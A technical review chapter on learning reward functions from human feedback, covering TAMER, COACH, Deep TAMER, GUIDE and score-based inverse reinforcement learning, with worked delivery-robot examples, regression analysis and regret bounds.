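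Residuals are less informative when there are many features. Buja and colleagues cite a 1996 result by Enno Mammen that the residuals then tend to look as the model assumes, for example normal, whatever the true distribution of the errors. They conclude that diagnostics should be mandatory but that satisfactory ones "may yet hide misspecification". Adding features until the diagnostic plots look right is also a problem, because the usual standard errors don't account for the search.

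A linear bias in the rewards is the most persistent of these failures. The trainer who adds 0.5 for every parcel does so on every mix of trips, so the weights stay the same when the distribution changes, and checking for such a change does not reveal the bias. The designer needs information from outside the trainer's scores to detect it. If the manager can say independently that delivering one parcel is worth 2, the designer can identify the extra 0.5. A second trainer with different habits would also help, although the designer could not tell from a disagreement alone which trainer is biased.

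## Human trainers as the source of reward, 2008 to 2017

The trainer in the previous sections was imaginary. Knox and Stone (2008) used real people in *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches an agent act and responds with positive or negative numbers, and the agent fits a linear model to these numbers with the online update. The agent receives no other reward, so its behaviour is correct if the trainer thinks it is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on how developers now train language models from people's judgements, counts TAMER among the first methods to resemble the modern ones.

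TAMER describes an action by what it changes. If f is the feature vector of the current state and f′ that of the state after the action, the action's features are the difference Δf = f′ − f, and the predicted reward is wᵀΔf. When the trainer responds with a number h, the weights move by step size × error × feature change:

w ← w + α(h − wᵀΔf)Δf.

The agent works out which state each available action would lead to and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It looks only one step ahead because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered the later consequences.

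For the delivery robot, f could hold the running totals of parcels delivered and carpets crossed, so that Δf describes a single trip. With the weights (0.55, −0.225) from the two updates in the earlier example, the robot would predict a reward of 0.325 for taking one parcel across one carpet, −0.125 for taking it across three, and 0 for staying put, so it would make the first trip. Since f is the same for every available action, this is the same as choosing the next state with the highest wᵀf′, which means the weights score states even though the trainer judges actions.

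### Tetris

Knox and Stone tested the method on Tetris, on a board 10 columns wide and 20 rows high. The agent chose where each falling piece would land. Its features were the heights of the ten columns, the height of the tallest, the nine differences in height between neighbouring columns, and the number of holes, meaning empty cells with a block above them. That makes 21 features, but Knox and Stone report 22, perhaps counting a constant, which the subtraction would turn into zero anyway. Nine people trained agents, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science. The trainers knew nothing about the features or the learning method.

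| Method | Lines cleared in game 3 | Peak average | Games needed for peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |
| Genetic algorithm | 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |

The comparison at game 3 favours TAMER because the three methods that scored zero had not begun to learn. They play 100 or 500 games before they first change their policy. Knox and Stone (2009) also report in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that the trainers had practised on two earlier agents. Still, TAMER learned very quickly. In Knox and Stone's own tests, Sarsa, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that also updates its weights after every step, cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games.

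Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not improve further. Knox and Stone suggested two reasons for the low peak. One was the constant step size, which keeps the weights from settling. The other was misspecification, since a weighted sum of these features may be good enough to choose moves that clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but not to predict a trainer's rewards. The cross-entropy method used a weighted sum of the same kind of features, but it searched directly for weights that play well, and those weights don't have to predict a trainer's rewards.

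### Rising standards, late feedback and silence

Animal trainers reward successive approximations of the behaviour they want, so an action that earns praise early on may earn nothing later. Knox and Stone expected people to train agents in the same way. In the noise model, the mean error would then fall over time. They therefore kept the step size constant, so that recent scores count for more than old ones. This may have reduced accuracy in Tetris, and in 2009 they acknowledged that they had not tested whether trainers' standards rise.

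Feedback also arrives late. In Tetris, the agent placed less than one piece per second, which left time to judge each move. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to climb one of them, and it took a new action about every 150 milliseconds. A trainer who pressed a key could be responding to any of several recent actions. Knox and Stone therefore assumed a probability density p for the trainer's delay. If action i began tᵢ seconds before the key press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its *credit* is the probability that the trainer meant that action:

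cᵢ = ∫ p(x) dx, from x = tᵢ₋₁ to x = tᵢ.

The credits add up to 1. The agent uses them as weights to average the recent feature vectors, φ̄ = Σᵢ cᵢφᵢ, and applies the online update to the average.

For Mountain Car they assumed a delay spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the key press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each.

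If the assumed delays are right, the expected score given the recent actions is wᵀφ̄, so regression on φ̄ gives unbiased weights even though nobody knows which action the trainer meant. If the delays are wrong, φ̄ contains measurement error and the weights are biased, as they were with the robot's carpet sensor. Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents with this method. Over the first five episodes, these agents did better on average than a version of Sarsa tuned for performance over 20 episodes. After that, the two were comparable.

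When the trainer does nothing, TAMER skips the update. The trainer may think the action was neither good nor bad, but may also be distracted, or satisfied and out of the room. Suppose the delivery robot has learned the weights (2, −1), its trainer goes home, and it keeps taking one parcel across one carpet. If it counted each silence as a score of zero, an update with α = 0.25 would halve the predicted reward after every trip, and the weights would drift toward (1.5, −1.5), where the predicted reward for the trip is zero.

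Skipping steps without feedback can also lose information. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) observe that some trainers use a lack of feedback as a signal, and their algorithms account for the trainer's strategy. If a trainer presses a key only after bad trips, the recorded scores are a biased sample of the trainer's opinions, and a model fitted to them will underrate the good trips. In some of the experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) instead updated the model at every step, with or without feedback. Those sessions lasted only a few minutes, so the trainer was less likely to walk away.

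### What does the trainer's number measure?

Suppose the delivery robot has to cross one carpet and then hand over a parcel, and the trainer scores each step separately. The true rewards are −1 for the crossing and +2 for the delivery. The right score for the crossing depends on what the scores mean. The table ignores discounting and assumes the robot always delivers the parcel once it is across.

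| Meaning of the score | Score for crossing the carpet |
|---|---|
| Reward for this step alone | −1 |
| Value of the action, including what follows | −1 + 2 = +1 |
| Improvement on usual behaviour, if the robot usually stays put | 1 − 0 = +1 |
| Improvement on usual behaviour, if it usually crosses | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Improvement on usual behaviour, if it usually takes a detour without carpets | 1 − 2 = −1 |

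TAMER treats the score as the value of the action. Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe human feedback as closer to a noisy, slightly delayed action value than to a reward. *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021) likewise equates TAMER with regression on Q\*, the value of each action if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. This lets an agent act well by picking the action with the highest value, without planning ahead, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the reward function. In the example, the score for crossing the carpet includes the value of the parcel on the other side, so regression gives the carpet a weight of +1 even though the manager dislikes having carpets crossed.

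Several earlier systems had treated trainers' numbers as rewards and maximised their discounted sum. Knox and Stone found that such an agent can gain more by going round in circles than by finishing the task, because people tend to give more positive than negative reward. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 did so, and the other gave equal amounts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a loop that earns 0.5 per step is worth 50.

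They tested this by fitting a reward model to each of the 19 Mountain Car trainers' feedback and having an agent maximise it under different discount factors. With γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ = 0.99, 18 did. These trainers had taught agents that looked only one step ahead, and they might have given another kind of agent different feedback. In a second experiment, new trainers taught a simulated robot to navigate a small maze while it learned with the discount factor being tested. Success again fell as γ rose, and about 87% of the trainers created at least one loop with a positive total reward.

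The ambiguity of the intercept explains much of this. If a trainer adds a constant c to every score, the ranking of the available actions stays the same, and so do TAMER's choices. But the total over an episode rises by c for every step, so an agent that maximises the total can gain by delaying the end of the episode. In a task that never ends, the constant adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Knox and Stone's results agree with this reasoning. When the robot returned to the start after reaching the goal, and the learner treated its experience as one continuous task, it learned well even with γ = 0.99.

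Their 2011 experiments had also given evidence against treating feedback as reward. On Mountain Car and a pole-balancing task, they combined models of trainers' feedback with each task's own reward. Using the models only to influence action choice worked better than adding their predictions to the reward. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) studied how people give feedback in a virtual animal-training task. In both experiments, people's feedback looked more like comments on individual actions than like rewards for the learner to accumulate.

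MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, challenged the assumption, shared by TAMER and the reward reading, that the score for an action doesn't depend on how the agent usually behaves. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without walking on green ones. The dog's behavior was scripted, and in the last of three episodes it always took a safe but unnecessarily long route. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers who had previously seen it walk through the green gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8. The average was −18.3 among those who had seen it take the same long route before, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best route.

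No fixed function of state and action can produce these averages, because the step was the same in all three groups. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that the score measures the action's *advantage*,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, and V(s) is the value of following that policy from the start. This is the improvement on usual behaviour in the carpet example. It explains why trainers praised the long route after worse behaviour and punished it after better behaviour. It does not explain why they punished a dog that merely repeated itself, since its advantage should have been zero. They may have been punishing the lack of progress.

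Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the score to change the policy directly:

θ ← θ + αh∇log π(a|s),

where θ holds the parameters of the policy π. A positive score makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. TAMER can do the opposite, because it first subtracts its prediction. If the model predicts a score of 4 and the trainer gives 1, the error is −3 and the predicted reward falls, although the trainer meant to praise the action. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect with a small wheeled robot. They gave it many rapid rewards for staying still near a ball, and a single reward for the same behaviour later made it drive away.

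Using COACH, the trainer taught that robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, while TAMER failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. However, the trainer was one of the authors and used strategies that suited COACH, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform with ordinary users. COACH also doesn't produce a reward model to inspect. If the scores are advantages, a fixed reward model is hard to fit to them, because the score for a good action approaches zero as the agent adopts it. The fitted weights then depend on how far training had progressed when the trainer gave the scores.

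Other methods use even less of the information in a trainer's numerical reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that in the 2013 Advise framework, each response only labels an action as right or wrong, and the label is correct with some fixed probability.

### From hand-made features to pixels

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) kept the action-value reading but replaced the hand-made features. Their agent played the Atari game Bowling from the two latest screen images, which contain 51,200 pixel values. Before any trainer took part, they trained a neural network to compress images from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. A second, smaller network then learned to predict the trainer's score for each of the game's four actions from these numbers. Trainers gave feedback only about once every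 25 time steps, so the agent stored all of it and learned from each response many times.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. After seven minutes the agents' average score was higher than their trainers', and by the end it was higher than a professional game tester's. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than the person who trained them. Two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods learned nothing useful in 15 minutes.

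The original linear TAMER also failed when another nine people trained agents with it. This shows that a weighted sum of raw pixels is a poor reward model, but the experiment did not test linear models with good features. The linear version had a weight for every pixel and action, about 205,000 weights, while a typical session produced only about 1,000 responses. It also lacked the compressed images and the stored feedback, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

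Deep TAMER also handles delay differently. It compares the trainer's score with the prediction for each recent action separately and weights the squared errors by credit, whereas TAMER compares the score with one averaged prediction. Warnell and colleagues thought that this better reflects a trainer's intention to judge individual actions. In a linear model, however, it would introduce a bias. If M is the mean of φ̄φ̄ᵀ and S is the average covariance of the feature vectors that share a response, the weights approach

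(M + S)⁻¹Mw,

which has the same form as the result for features measured with error. Each action takes on part of its neighbours' scores. Deep TAMER assumed delays of 0.2 to 4 seconds, so at 20 time steps per second a single response applied to about 76 of them. This evidently left the ranking of actions good enough for Bowling, but it would matter to someone who wanted to interpret the predicted rewards.

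### Later revisions

According to the 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the central theoretical contribution of this work was recognizing that human feedback is not an ordinary reward. But *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) treated feedback as an ordinary reward and had success. Trainers moved a mouse over a scale to give a continuous stream of scores, which the agent added to the task's own reward. Fifty people took part, none of whom knew the tasks or algorithms beforehand. Ten minutes of feedback raised the success rate by up to 30% over the same kind of learning without a trainer.

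This does not refute the earlier finding about loops. In GUIDE's two maze tasks, every step carried a penalty of 1 and the trainer's score was at most 1, so the agent could not gain reward by walking in circles.

A second network in GUIDE learned to predict the trainer's scores by regression and replaced the trainer after the session. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the data from the 50 trainers and found that the same person often scored similar behaviour very differently at different times. They attribute this to shifting standards, which Knox and Stone had only conjectured. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers' feedback depends on the learner's current behaviour, which could have the same effect.

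Ji and Chen address this by comparing scores only within five-second windows. Each window contains ten scores, which form 45 pairs. The new model learns which behaviour in each pair scored higher, and treats differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. If the trainer's standard adds a slowly changing bias b(t) to every score, the bias is almost the same for both scores in a pair, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Least squares on the differences would also remove the bias, and would keep the sizes of the differences, which Ji and Chen discard. Both methods also remove the constant part of the reward.

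With feedback from the 15 trainers who had done best on cognitive tests, agents trained on these comparisons outperformed GUIDE's regression in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in one of the mazes. Ji and Chen then had the 50 separate models vote on each pair and trained a new model on the results. This gave the best performance with either group, and in both mazes it beat a detailed reward function written by experts. However, the new model represents a consensus that an individual trainer may disagree with.

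## Scores for whole trajectories, 2013 to 2020

A TAMER trainer responds while the agent is acting, so the agent has to guess which action each response refers to. A judge who scores the whole trajectory at the end removes this guesswork, but one score then covers every step. In 2013 Layla El Asri, Romain Laroche and Olivier Pietquin proposed a way to turn such scores into a reward for each state in dialogue systems. Their method works if the reward is linear in known features.

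### Why one score can be enough

Abbeel and Ng wrote a policy's expected return as wᵀμ(π), and the same step works for a single trajectory. If it passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, its discounted sum of rewards is wᵀx, where

x = Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)

is the trajectory's *discounted feature sum*. The weights in wᵀx are the same ones that determine the reward of a single state. If the judge's score v equals wᵀx plus noise with mean zero, a regression of the scores on the feature sums estimates w, and wᵀφ(s) then gives a reward for any state s.

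Suppose the delivery robot's manager scores whole mornings instead of trips, discounting each successive trip by γ = 0.9. On Monday the robot makes its four usual trips in order, so x = (3.27, 2.44) and the noiseless score is 4.10. On Tuesday it makes only the first two, so x = (1, 0.9) and the noiseless score is 1.1. These two equations have only one solution, w = (2, −1), even though the manager did not score any trip individually.

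Totals can still carry much less information than separate scores. Suppose each morning consists of ten trips drawn at random from the usual four kinds. Without discounting, the morning totals are about 10 ± 2.2 parcels and 7.5 ± 1.4 carpets. The mornings resemble one another, and only the differences between them help separate the two weights. The table gives approximate standard errors for a noise variance of 0.0433 per trip.

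| Scores collected | Parcel weight | Carpet weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 single trips, each with a score | 0.024 | 0.034 |
| 100 mornings, one total each, with the errors of ten trips added up | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| 100 mornings, one total each, with a single error of the usual size | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 100 mornings, a score for each of the 1,000 trips | 0.008 | 0.011 |

If the errors add up, a morning's total gives about as much information as the score for one trip, so nine-tenths of the work adds almost nothing. If the manager makes only one error per morning, however long the morning is, the total gives about as much information as ten separate scores.

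Scores for whole trajectories can leave some weights undetermined even with unlimited data. Suppose the robot leaves its charging station once each morning and returns once, and the designer has a feature for each event. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward for leaving and subtracting 1 from the reward for returning leaves every total unchanged, so the two weights are not identifiable. This is an example of the earlier transformation that adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward. It can be detected from individual readings, but when the rewards are totaled, the added terms cancel except at the two ends of the trajectory. The totals therefore stay the same if every trajectory starts and ends at the charging station and Φ is zero there.

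The judge also has to add up rewards, at least approximately. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) states this requirement explicitly and compares it to the usual assumption that an agent maximises a discounted sum. But a person who rates a morning from 1 to 10 may be giving something closer to an average. Suppose the robot makes either one trip or four in a morning, equally often, and each trip delivers one parcel without crossing a carpet. The total rewards are 2 and 8, but the average per trip is 2 in both cases. Regressing the averages on the number of parcels gives a weight of 10/17, or 0.59, instead of 2. The designer could correct this by dividing each feature sum by the number of trips, but would first have to find out how the manager arrives at a score.

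### Score-based inverse reinforcement learning

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, provided a theory for the 2013 method. Given n trajectories with feature sums xᵢ and scores vᵢ, their estimator is

ŵ = ((1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ)⁻¹ (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢvᵢ,

which is ordinary least squares with feature sums in place of features. Any policy may have produced the trajectories, good or bad, so an expert can score the logs of a system that is already in use. The learner needs no model of how actions lead to new states until it computes a policy from the finished reward function. El Asri and colleagues warn against the apparent shortcut of treating the score as a reward for the last state. Two trajectories can end in the same state after very different histories, and the score belongs to the whole history.

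Their main assumption is that some weight vector w makes every score equal to wᵀx plus noise with mean zero. The true reward therefore has to lie in the span of the features, which rules out missing features. They also assume that the noise is *subgaussian* with parameter σ, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ². Any bounded noise satisfies this for some σ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards is at most

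(λ_M/λ_m) · σ²(d + 2√(d ln(9/δ)) + 2 ln(9/δ))/n,

plus terms that shrink faster than 1/n. Here d is the number of features, and the mean is over any distribution of states one cares about. λ_M is the largest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over those states, and λ_m is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ over trajectories.

The fraction with n in its denominator bounds the error in predicting scores. If ŵ is off by a vector u, the expected squared error in a score is uᵀE[xxᵀ]u, which is at least λ_m‖u‖². The squared error in the rewards is at most λ_M‖u‖², so it is at most λ_M/λ_m times the expected squared error in a score. If some combination of features sums to nearly zero over every trajectory, λ_m is close to zero, and the learner may predict scores very well while getting the rewards badly wrong.

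The bound holds only if

n ≥ 6ρ²d ln(9d/δ),

where ρ limits how unusual any single trajectory can be. Specifically, xᵀE[xxᵀ]⁻¹x must never exceed ρ²d. Its average is exactly d, so ρ is at least 1. This quantity plays the same role as leverage: if a few rare trajectories carry most of the information about some weight, the learner needs enough data to be sure of seeing them.

A second bound states that the policy that is optimal for the estimated rewards has a mean squared loss of value of at most 2(C₁ + C₂)/(1 − γ)² times the bound on the reward error. The coefficients C₁ and C₂ measure how much more often the policy that is optimal for the true rewards and the learned policy visit some states than those states occur under the chosen distribution. Both coefficients are at least 1, so with γ = 0.9 the multiplier is at least 400. El Asri and colleagues acknowledge that the coefficients are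 hard to estimate in practice.

### Tests on random problems and simulated dialogues

El Asri and colleagues first tested the method on 50 randomly generated decision processes, each with 100 states and five actions. Each state had a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.9 a trajectory's true score could not exceed 10. A random policy produced the trajectories, which averaged about 100 steps. To imitate a judge with a whole-number scale, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each true score and rounded the result. They then measured how far the optimal policy for the learned rewards fell short of the optimal policy for the true rewards. The shortfall decreased towards zero as the number of trajectories grew from 100 to 1,000. With 500 trajectories, it grew and became more variable as they raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 5.

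These experiments do not test the main assumption. The feature vector had one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others, so every possible reward function was a weighted sum of the features and misspecification could not occur. The scores were also discounted sums by construction. The theorem does not cover these experiments, because with 100 features its condition on n requires more than 4,000 trajectories for any δ, and the largest test had 1,000.

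A policy can be good here even when the estimated rewards are inaccurate. If we treat the visited states as independent, evenly spread draws, 1,000 trajectories estimate each state's reward with a standard error of about 0.15, roughly half the rewards' own standard deviation of 0.29. Planning can tolerate such errors because it adds up the rewards of many states, and many of the errors cancel.

El Asri and colleagues next tested when scores are worth the effort of collecting. Scores were most useful when the recorded behaviour was poor. The experiment compared their method with two that learn from demonstrations alone: Abbeel and Ng's algorithm and the later SCIRL, which treats the demonstrated action as the correct label for its state. The demonstrator acted optimally in some states and at random in the rest. With 300 trajectories, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched the score-based method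 only when the demonstrator was optimal in about 60% of states, and SCIRL when it was optimal in about 40%. With 500 trajectories, these figures rose to 80% and 55%.

The last test, on a system that schedules appointments by voice, began with 1,734 real conversations that users had rated from 1 to 10. El Asri and colleagues fitted a model that predicts the rating from the number of turns, the number of utterances the speech recogniser rejected, its average confidence and how well the task was completed. They then simulated new dialogues with random system behaviour, scored them with this model, estimated a reward function and trained a policy on it. The table compares the results with those of a hand-written policy.

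| Policy | Predicted rating | Turns | Rejected utterances | Task completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 8.27 | 6.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Learned from 500 scored dialogues | 8.37 | 5.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Learned from 1,000 | 8.42 | 4.9 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Learned from 1,500 | 8.45 | 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.79 |

The gain of 0.18 points came from shorter conversations, but the appointments were less suitable. No person rated the new dialogues, so the rating model is the only evidence of whether users would welcome this trade. If the model gives too little weight to task completion, the reward function learned from its scores will too.

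### Satellite terrain and a bound without probabilities

Burchfiel and colleagues studied the same regression under its 2013 name, Distance Minimization IRL, or DM-IRL. They did not want to assume anything about how the trajectories arose, so their guarantee contains no probabilities. Let δ now be the largest error in any of the judge's scores and ε the largest residual of the fit. If the feature expectations of the truly best policy and of the learned policy both lie in the *convex hull* of the scored feature sums, meaning that each is a weighted average of them, then the learned policy's value is at most

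2(δ + ε)

below the best possible.

For a scored trajectory, the fitted score is within ε of the judge's score, which is within δ of the true score, so the fitted score is off by at most δ + ε. The same bound holds for any weighted average of scored trajectories. Under the fitted weights, the learned policy scores at least as high as the best policy. At worst, the fitted score is δ + ε too high for the learned policy and δ + ε too low for the best one.

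This argument allows the errors to be biased, since it doesn't average them. For the same reason, more data do not tighten the bound, and the worst error is likely to grow as scores are added. The designer can calculate ε after the fit but has to assume δ.

The convex-hull condition is also demanding, because it requires at least one scored trajectory to be worth as much as the best policy earns on average. If the best policy's feature expectations are a weighted average of the scored feature sums, then its value is the same weighted average of the trajectories' true scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A collection of uniformly poor trajectories therefore cannot satisfy the condition, although learning from poor trajectories is one of the method's attractions.

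Burchfiel and colleagues write a new feature vector outside the hull as a sum of nonnegative multiples of the scored ones. The error in its value is at most α(δ + ε), where α is the smallest possible total of the multiples. For the delivery robot's original four trips, each treated as a one-step trajectory, the largest scoring error and the largest residual are both 0.2. Taking one parcel across three carpets has features (1, 3), which equal the features of trip 3 plus twice those of trip 2. So α is 3, and the predicted reward of −1.13 could be off by up to 1.2. The actual error is 0.13.

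For their experiments, Burchfiel and colleagues divided a satellite image into 1,350 squares and assigned each a reward by hand: 10 for road, 1 for grass, 0 for dirt, −5 for shrubs and −10 for trees. Five features gave the estimated share of each type of terrain in a square. A program simulated the expert throughout by computing the true score of each trajectory and then distorting it. They measured success as the value of the learned policy divided by that of the best policy, after shifting all rewards so that the lowest was zero.

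With 30 random trajectories and scores rounded to only five levels, the learned policies achieved more than 0.8 of the optimal value on average. In another test, the program changed each score by a random amount of up to 100% of its value, and nine trajectories were enough to reach nearly 0.8. The shift in rewards inflates these figures. It makes grass worth 11 and road 20, so an agent that always stays on the grass would earn 55% as much as one that always stays on the road.

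The researchers then replaced the five features with about 63,000 general-purpose image measurements, including colour histograms and the outputs of texture filters. With only 30 scores, infinitely many weight vectors fit perfectly, so they chose one with LASSO, which penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and so sets most weights to zero. With noiseless scores, the learned policy achieved more than 88% of the optimal value, and it still did well when scores were off by up to about 12%. The method also worked when it learned from trajectories in the left half of the image, where three imperfect demonstrators moved in different ways, and then had to navigate the right half.

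Burchfiel and colleagues say that DM-IRL estimates the expert's actual reward function, whereas other inverse methods find one that explains the behaviour. This is correct when there are at least as many linearly independent feature sums as weights. With 63,000 features and 30 scores, that condition cannot be met, and the weights depend largely on the preference for sparse solutions. The experiment shows that such weights can still be good enough for navigation.

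### When the learner chooses its own trajectories

When only a few scores are available, it helps to score the most informative trajectories. Burchfiel and colleagues prove that finding a policy with a given feature expectation is strongly NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. But their construction works only for policies that take a fixed action in each state. If the policy can choose actions at random and the transition probabilities are known, the achievable feature expectations form a convex set, and linear programming can find a suitable policy.

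Choosing trajectories also creates a statistical problem. Suppose a route is worth 0.5, each reading is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, and staying put is worth 0. The robot tries the route once, and tries it again only if the first reading was positive. Half of the time it reads −0.5 and stops. Otherwise it reads 1.5, tries again, and ends with an average of either 1.5 or 0.5. The expected estimate is therefore

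½ × (−0.5) + ½ × 1.0 = 0.25,

half the true value, although every reading was unbiased. The earlier proof that least squares is unbiased assumed that the features do not depend on the noise. Here they do, because the first error determines whether there is a second observation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) analysed a learner that chooses a policy for each of K episodes and sees only the path it took and the total reward. Each state-action pair has its own unknown reward between 0 and 1, so with S states and A actions there are SA weights. The feature sum x counts how often each pair occurred in an episode's H steps, and the learner estimates the rewards by ridge regression with penalty λ.

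Efroni and colleagues treat this as a *linear bandit*, in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector and observes its inner product with an unknown weight vector, plus noise. Here, choosing a policy means choosing a vector of expected visit counts. But their regression uses the counts that actually occurred. The learner knows these even without a model of the environment, so errors in such a model do not distort the reward estimates.

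To handle adaptively chosen data, they use a *confidence ellipsoid*. Let G = λI + Σxxᵀ, summed over past episodes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights satisfy

(w − ŵ)ᵀG(w − ŵ) ≤ ℓ²

after every episode k, where

ℓ = √(¼SAH ln((1 + kH²/λ)/δ)) + √(λSA).

The first term in ℓ accounts for noise, since a sum of H independent rewards between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most H/4. The second accounts for the bias from the ridge penalty. The guarantee holds for all episodes at once, however the learner chose its policies, whereas an ordinary 95% interval can fail if the learner uses the results to decide when to stop.

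The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the data have covered and wide in the others. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue s, it extends ℓ/√s on either side of the estimate. Suppose the delivery robot has made 100 trips, each with one parcel and one carpet, and λ is 1. In the direction where both weights rise together, the eigenvalue is 201, so the ellipsoid extends only 0.07ℓ. In the direction where one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, the eigenvalue stays at 1 however many such trips the robot makes, so the ellipsoid extends ℓ. Without the ridge penalty, it would extend infinitely far in that second direction.

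The learner chooses the policy with the largest value of

xᵀŵ + ℓ√(xᵀG⁻¹x),

where x is now the policy's expected feature sum. This is the highest value the policy could have if the true weights lie anywhere in the ellipsoid. The principle is known as *optimism*. After its 100 trips, the robot estimates both weights at about 0.5. A purely greedy robot would keep taking one parcel across one carpet, for an estimated reward of 1. The optimistic value of that trip is 1.0 + 0.10ℓ, while that of delivering a parcel without crossing a carpet is 0.5 + 0.71ℓ. If ℓ is above about 0.8, the robot tries the trip without a carpet and discovers that it is worth 2.

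Optimism also limits the total cost of exploring. As long as the true weights are in the ellipsoid, the chosen policy's optimistic value is at least the best policy's true value. The loss in an episode is therefore at most twice the uncertainty term, ℓ√(xᵀG⁻¹x). An episode with a large uncertainty term tends to enlarge G where it was small, so such episodes can't continue for long. Efroni and colleagues prove that the *regret*, the total shortfall against the best policy over K episodes, is at most of order

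SAH√K,

up to a logarithmic factor, when the learner knows how actions lead to new states. The average loss per episode falls like 1/√K. Progress can be slow, though. No policy can lose more than H per episode, so if we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound becomes informative only after (SA)² episodes. With 100 states and five actions, that is 250,000.

Maximising the optimistic value is NP-hard in general, so the paper proposes *Thompson sampling* as a practical alternative. The learner adds random noise to its estimated rewards, with more noise in uncertain directions, and plans as if the noisy estimates were correct. This needs only ordinary planning, but it raises the bound to (SA)^(3/2)H√K. When the learner also has to estimate the effects of its actions, the bound is S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, provided that SA is at least H.

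Low regret does not require accurate weights. Some feature combinations may be impossible in the environment, so no policy can separate the weights involved. The robot may also avoid combinations that are possible. Once even the optimistic value of crossing wet paint falls below that of the best alternative, the robot stops crossing it and never learns whether the penalty is 5 or 6. A designer who wants the reward function itself has to collect data for that purpose.

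One way to do so is to start with a planned phase of exploration. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, choose the initial mix of policies to maximize the smallest eigenvalue of the expected information matrix, a criterion called *E-optimal design*. This reduces Efroni and colleagues' regret bound by a factor of √H. The method requires that some mix of policies makes the matrix invertible, which is the rank condition.

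### Later results on the price of a total

Much of the later work is about how much a learner loses by seeing only totals. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) studies this for a fixed set of trajectories, fitting per-step rewards to noiseless totals by least squares. It proves a bound on the error in a policy's value that depends polynomially on the number of steps and on how well the data cover individual choices, rather than complete sequences. Individual choices are much easier to cover. If an agent makes ten choices between two actions at random, each action at a given step appears in about half of the trajectories, but any particular sequence of ten appears on average only once in 1,024. A learner that could trust its estimates only for complete sequences it had seen often would need twice as much data for each additional step.

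Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated the exact order of the number of trajectories a learner needs when each trajectory has only one label. If the data cover the best policy's choices well, coming within ε of that policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, compared with a known lower bound of H³/ε² when every step has a reward. The extra factor of H remains even when the environment is deterministic and only the rewards are unknown.

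Du and colleagues divided each episode into m equal segments, with one total per segment, and found that increasing m barely improves the regret. In an experiment with 100-step episodes, the regret was almost the same for small m and slightly lower for large m. This seems to differ from Ren and Xie's conclusion, but the two papers make different assumptions. In Du and colleagues' model, the noise of a total is the sum of independent errors at each step, and the same rewards apply at every step. Ren and Xie allow the rewards to differ between steps and require only that the label lies between 0 and H and has the right mean, so it can be much noisier. Regret also measures only the quality of the chosen policies, not the accuracy of the individual weights. For the delivery robot's weights, ten scores per morning were much better than one total when the errors added up.

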